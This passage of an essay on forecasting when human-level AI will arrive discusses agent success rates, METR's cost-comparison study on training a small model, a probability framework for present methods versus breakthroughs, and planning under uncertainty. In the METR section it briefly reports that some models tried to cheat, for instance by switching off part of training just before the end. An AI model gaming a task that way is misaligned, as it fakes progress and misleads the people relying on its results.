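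These failures don't look random. A 2.8-hour task contains about ten 16-minute pieces. If agents failed a fifth of those pieces at random and could never recover, they would complete only about 11% of the longer tasks, but they completed 46%. They must either be correcting many of their mistakes or failing mainly at particular kinds of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

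OpenAI's data have their own weaknesses. For its September report, OpenAI sampled 2% of conversations and used an AI to judge whether each task had succeeded, leaving out unclear cases. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give AI. They may avoid tasks they expect it to get wrong, which raises the success rate, or give it harder work as it improves, which hides some of the progress. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether its gap is growing.

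Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to treat an hour on a benchmark as an hour of a researcher's job, but it's weaker evidence that progress is slow. If the 80% figure stays near 15 minutes for another year while scores on METR's tests keep rising, the case that AI lacks some ability, such as learning on the job, will be much stronger.

### AI working alone on a training task

METR has also compared what AI and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the study, which used a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

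METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve a version from March 2026. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which an AI and people achieve equal gains. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort in the whole project.

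The competition's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI's ideas usable and especially liked one from GPT-5.5, but considered most of the rest minor changes to settings. Some models tried to cheat, for instance by switching off part of the training just before the end.

The test was hard because volunteers had already found so many improvements, but much of AI research is hard for the same reason. A bigger limitation is that the models worked alone. A researcher who knows when to use an AI and when to ignore it may get much better results from it. METR's findings at Anthropic concern people and AI working together. The models in the study are also several generations old. Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%.

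### New approaches or faster work on the old one

None of this evidence shows whether AI can find a new basic approach to AI. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those who worked on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial training had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. OpenAI's staff also think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one was not at all sure this would last. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers in the first eight months of 2026.

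That may reflect how people use AI as much as what it can do. Researchers who enjoy choosing the direction of a project have little reason to hand that part over. In mathematics, where people have applied AI directly to famous problems, it has produced at least one construction that a specialist considered completely new. But results are easier to check in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, while a new way of building AI may look worse than existing methods until someone spends a great deal of money and computing power on it.

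METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed new ideas or mostly faster coding and better-run experiments. The answer may be in the redacted pages. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Another year without a new approach would be weak evidence that AI can't help find one. If an idea as important as the transformer appears once every nine years on average, there is an 89% chance that none will appear in a given year. If AI has doubled that rate, the chance is still 80%.

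## Weighing unknown breakthroughs against trends

A forecaster may be unsure whether to extend METR's curve or assume that human-level AI requires an undiscovered idea. She can estimate the chance that present methods are enough, make a separate forecast for each case, and weight the two forecasts by their probabilities.

### One forecast from two claims

Let *q* be the chance that the present path suffices, meaning that companies can reach human-level AI with larger models, more training and the kind of improvement they already find every year or two. Let *a* be the chance of human-level AI within five years if the present path does suffice, and *b* the chance if AI needs a breakthrough first. The overall chance is then

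*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

These figures are only illustrative. Suppose *a* is 60%. At its current pace, METR's curve would reach tasks as long as a forty-year career within about three and a half years, but growth could slow, and real work is messier than METR's tasks. Suppose *b* is 25%, roughly the chance Alexander gives, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, of finding an idea as big as deep learning within five years. If AI needs two such ideas, one after the other, suppose *b* falls to 5%.

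| Chance that the present path suffices (*q*) | Overall chance if the alternative is one breakthrough | Overall chance if the alternative is two breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 16% |

Someone who thinks present methods will probably fail, with *q* at 0.2, should still put the chance of human-level AI within five years at about one in three if only one idea is missing. If two ideas are missing, the chance is half that. For someone with *q* at 0.8, the number of missing ideas hardly matters, because most of the probability comes from the case where present methods succeed.

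Forecasters may disagree about which branch an advance belongs to, such as whether the training on checkable problems that began in 2024 is part of the present path or a breakthrough. This needn't change the total. Suppose a forecaster with *q* at 0.5 decides that some of the improvements she expects are big enough to count as breakthroughs, and lowers *q* to 0.3. The cases she has moved keep their 60% chance, so *b* rises from 25% to 35% and the total is still 42.5%. It would be a mistake to lower *q* without raising *b*, which is easy to do when "it needs a new paradigm" sounds like a statement about the date.

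### The evidence for each number

The main evidence about *q* is what models can and can't do. In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski first argued that each GPT model had written like a more advanced student than the last, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from human writing, so human level is where you would expect them to stop. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it. The proofs of autumn 2026 reopen the question for mathematics, where models have now gone well past the human work they learned from, but less so for skills that no computer can check.

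At a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, an audience member compared AI research to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen can name a shortcoming of language models and Demski can suggest a fix, but after several rounds Demski should expect more shortcomings that nobody has named yet. That is a reason for a lower *q*. Demski answered that AI can help with the research before it overcomes all its shortcomings. If he is right, current methods could fall short of human-level AI and still make it arrive sooner.

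AI's help with finding new ideas raises *b*, the chance of a breakthrough. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate that gives a 25% chance of one within five years, and AI doubles the rate. Five years of research then equal ten at the old rate, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.75², or 44%. If *q*, the probability that present methods are enough, is 0.2, the total chance of human-level AI within five years rises from 32% to 47%. If *q* is 0.8, it rises only from 53% to 57%. AI's ability to help find new ideas therefore matters most to people who doubt that present methods are enough, although optimists about those methods talk about it more.

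In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said the prospects for AI improving itself depend largely on what kind of work progress requires. Current models may manage hill climbing, which means making many small improvements. They haven't yet shown that they can produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units. METR's report on Anthropic is strong evidence about hill climbing and weak evidence about creative ideas, so it should raise estimates of AI's ability at the first more than at the second.

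The record of recent forecasts also bears on *a*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and Todd's own figures for what the trend implied by the end of 2026 were also too low. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic, but anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. However, Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028, which could slow the trend just when many forecasters expect it to reach human level.

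A doubt should lower only one of the numbers, because lowering both for the same reason gives a date that is too late. Suppose someone thinks that METR's tasks leave out judgement. She should lower *a* if she expects the same methods to improve judgement a few years later, or *q* if she thinks improving it needs a new idea.

### How wide the result should be

The combined forecast is wide even if the forecast on the first branch isn't. In the next table, *q* is 0.5. The figures for the present path are again illustrative, and those for a breakthrough come from applying Lindy's law to an idea as big as deep learning.

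| Within | If the present path suffices | If AI needs a breakthrough | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 11% | 18% |
| 5 years | 60% | 24% | 42% |
| 10 years | 85% | 38% | 62% |
| 20 years | 95% | 56% | 75% |
| 40 years | 98% | 71% | 85% |

The combined chance passes 10% within two years and is still below 90% after forty, so the 80% interval is more than 38 years long. Most of that length comes from the second branch, where the wait for a breakthrough could be very long. If five years pass without human-level AI, the forecaster should lower *q* from 0.5 to about 0.35, because a delay is more likely if AI needs a breakthrough. Her expected wait will then get longer, but this doesn't mean her original forecast was a mistake.

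Ord gave a different argument for wide forecasts in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). His first reason is that intelligent, well-informed people still disagree about the date. To justify a narrow forecast, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of the people who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do. But if two people are equally good judges, each has a half chance of being the one who sees more clearly. Many of the people who disagree with you also come from other fields and know things that no one person can assess.

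Ord's second reason is that many of these people's own forecasts cover a wide range of dates. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's dates had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

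Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, gave an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050 in his early 2026 forecast. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. In September, Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA, and Digg reported a higher estimate from him on 25 November.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
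| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, as Ord reported in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
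| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65% |

These forecasts are not fully independent. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt when estimating how fast AI's help to programmers was growing. Demski admitted that his median for superintelligence was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. If forecasters agree because they listen to one another, their agreement is weak evidence, which supports Ord's advice not to trust any narrow range.

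The forecasts have also been unstable. Lifland's median for AI as good as top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. A year later, he expected AI to replace a company's best researchers in 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 at 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog. In November, after METR's report, the group's estimates for that date ranged from 35% to 65%. Forecasters should respond to surprising news, but those whose dates have moved by years in both directions have good reason to expect them to move again.

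Ord's argument has limits too. METR's staff have seen evidence about Anthropic that the public hasn't, so they needn't treat every outsider as equally informed. Broad forecasts can also disagree about the next few years, on which many plans depend, and advice to keep a forecast broad doesn't help anyone choose between them. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 63% chance by January 2033, whereas Ord gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years. Ord's event is more demanding and his period is nearly two years shorter, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

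People who were cautious about evidence long tended to favour late dates. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) explains that they thought early dates depended on vague hunches and fragile chains of argument, and that a careful person should wait for clear empirical trends. Schubert shares some of that caution but is no longer sure that it favours late dates. The trends now exist and are good evidence about *a*, but both sides still rely heavily on hunches about *q*.

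### When a narrow forecast would be justified

In February 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that AI resembling a country of geniuses in a data centre would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, and *b*, the chance that AI arrives in time if it needs an unknown breakthrough, stays at 25%, then *q*, the chance that present methods suffice, must be at least 93%. That minimum assumes that AI is sure to arrive in time if present methods suffice. Amodei may have evidence for such a high *q*, but a steep curve isn't enough, because the curve may not include everything human-level AI needs.

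A confident late forecast is at least as hard to justify. Suppose someone gives human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. If five ideas as big as the transformer were missing, and such ideas came one after another about every nine years, the chance of finding all five in time would be about 7%. But the chance is 95% in the first branch, where present methods are enough, so the probability of that branch, *q*, would have to be below about 0.03 to keep the total under 10%. If *q* were 0.2, the total would be 25%. To say "not for decades" with confidence, a forecaster therefore needs good evidence that many ideas are missing and near-certainty that present methods won't be enough.

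New evidence could justify confidence in either an early or a late date. A model that learned an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee, and then did it reliably for months, would remove one of the main reasons for a low *q*. If models also matched good researchers at choosing what to work on, a narrow forecast of a few years could be reasonable. An enforced international ban, or several years in which much more computing power and research brought almost no improvement, might justify a narrow late forecast.

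Forecasts of easier events can be narrower. Legg's provisional estimate puts 65% of the probability for minimal AGI within a period of about 13 months. Present models can already do many of the tasks that minimal AGI requires, so *q* should be higher for it than for AI that matches top experts at everything. The estimate still leaves about a one-in-three chance that minimal AGI comes later.

### Whether the numbers are worth using

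Nobody has measured *q*, and "42.5%" looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor made a similar complaint about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In the subtitle of their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe the problem as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". According to Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), they think forecasts of rare, unique or distant events shouldn't inform policy unless the system involved is purely physical.

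The objection also applies to AI timelines, because the arrival of human-level AI is a unique event that depends on people as well as machines. But it doesn't apply equally to *a*, *b* and *q*. A forecaster can check the trend behind *a* every few months, while the estimate of *b* rests on a handful of past breakthroughs and the estimate of *q* rests on judgement alone.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that such probabilities are still useful. One benefit is that a record of them shows who has consistently predicted AI progress well. This works for next year's test scores but less well for *q*, since forecasters who disagree about *q* can make the same short-term predictions. More modestly, stating *q* lets two people find out whether they disagree about present methods, the speed of the trend or the number of missing ideas, instead of knowing only that they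 disagree about whether human-level AI will arrive soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates. Suppose *q* could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and *b* anything from 5% to 25%. The chance of human-level AI within five years is then between 16% and 53%. If a £1 billion precaution would save a government £10 billion if human-level AI arrived in that time, its expected savings exceed its cost at any chance above 10%. The whole range is above 10%, so the government can justify the precaution without settling on a single estimate.

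If the same precaution costs £4 billion, it pays off only if the chance is above 40%, and the range doesn't settle whether it is. The government still has to decide, and if it turns the precaution down to save money, it is acting as if the chance were below 40%, even if no one has written down a number. The ends of the range are also judgements, and someone who allows *q* to be close to zero will get a lower bound near 5%. A range is therefore most useful for finding the decisions that don't depend on the disputed numbers.

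Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, pointed out on AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's earlier name) that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make things worse. He added that it isn't clear that restrictions are right either. By the same reasoning, uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive counts against confident late dates as well as confident early ones.

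### Reading uncertainty as safety

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander writes that people used this argument about AI timelines for years, but that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Cowen concluded that extinction was only one of many distant possibilities and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander compares this to astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not conclude that the ship was safe just because they didn't know what to expect from it.

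Alexander considers three ways to repair Cowen's argument, each of which has a parallel in arguments about dates. One is to start from a low base rate of extinction, since none of the hundred or so major inventions in history has killed everyone. Alexander replies that a more intelligent species of human or near-human has appeared about a dozen times, and each time it wiped out its predecessor. A forecaster can likewise cite seventy years without human-level AI or seven years of steep improvement, and has to explain why one is the better guide.

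Listing a hundred possible outcomes doesn't make each one 1% likely. Similarly, 2028 doesn't have a 1% chance of being the year human-level AI arrives just because it is one year in a century. With so many researchers and so much money going into AI, 2028 is a more likely year than 2098.

The last mistake is to assume that something won't happen until someone proves it will. Alexander's example is the early months of the coronavirus, when doctors treated the lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax. Nobody has proved that AI will or won't reach human level by 2030.

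Alexander's rule of giving any statement a 50% chance under complete uncertainty doesn't work for dates. If human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, it has no chance of arriving in between. To set a timeline, a forecaster has to use some evidence about how AI develops, however weak.

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that more uncertainty doesn't always make the future look better. If failure is the default, being unsure whether anyone will prevent it is no reason for optimism. How uncertainty changes a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive also depends on where the forecaster starts. Someone who gives a 90% chance that it arrives within two years should lower that figure after admitting how little anyone knows, while someone who gives a 2% chance that it arrives within ten years should raise it.

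### Planning for early and late dates

Ord warns against two mistakes that he thinks government ministers are likely to make. The first is to hear that experts are uncertain and then adopt whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the uncertainty has gone, when only hasty and clumsy measures may be left.

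Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By these estimates, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay, agreed that forecasts should be wide but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that work aimed at early dates does more good per hour because fewer people will have had time to do it, it will apply to a world much like today's, and AI is more dangerous if it comes before anyone is ready. He also expected most of this work to remain useful if AI came late.

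Suppose preparing for AI helps only if AI arrives in the period the work was meant for. At Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival in the next five years, an hour spent preparing for early dates has to do four times as much good, if those dates prove right, to be as worthwhile as an hour spent on later ones. At 42.5%, it has to do only 1.35 times as much. If early work stays useful later, as Greenblatt expects, the required multiple is even smaller.

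Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that neglect and danger matter, but disputes that they settle the matter. Greater danger doesn't always mean that people can do more about it. If human-level AI arrives next year, a student who has just started learning about AI safety may be too late to help. Another reader doubted that preparing for early dates does little harm, since Anthropic and others have used the prospect of early AI as a reason to build it themselves.

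Slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write, publish and circulate it. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI comes first, the book's expected value falls to 80% of what it would otherwise be. If the chance is 42.5%, it falls to 57.5%, which is still more than that of a quick project worth half the book's full value. Ord defends founding organisations, training researchers and starting new fields of study on the same grounds, and thinks people who work on AI's dangers probably do too little of this kind of work.

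The date that matters also depends on what someone is planning for. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of knowledge work in less than three years, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, because so much has to go right before a new ability changes how people work. A labour ministry may therefore have years to act after human-level AI exists, but people trying to make sure that such an AI is safe have to finish before anyone builds it.

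In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it assumes we have more time than that, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Ord describes the changes a fallback has to cope with. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips. The core technology may also have changed, as it did in the nine years before 2026, when large language models first appeared.
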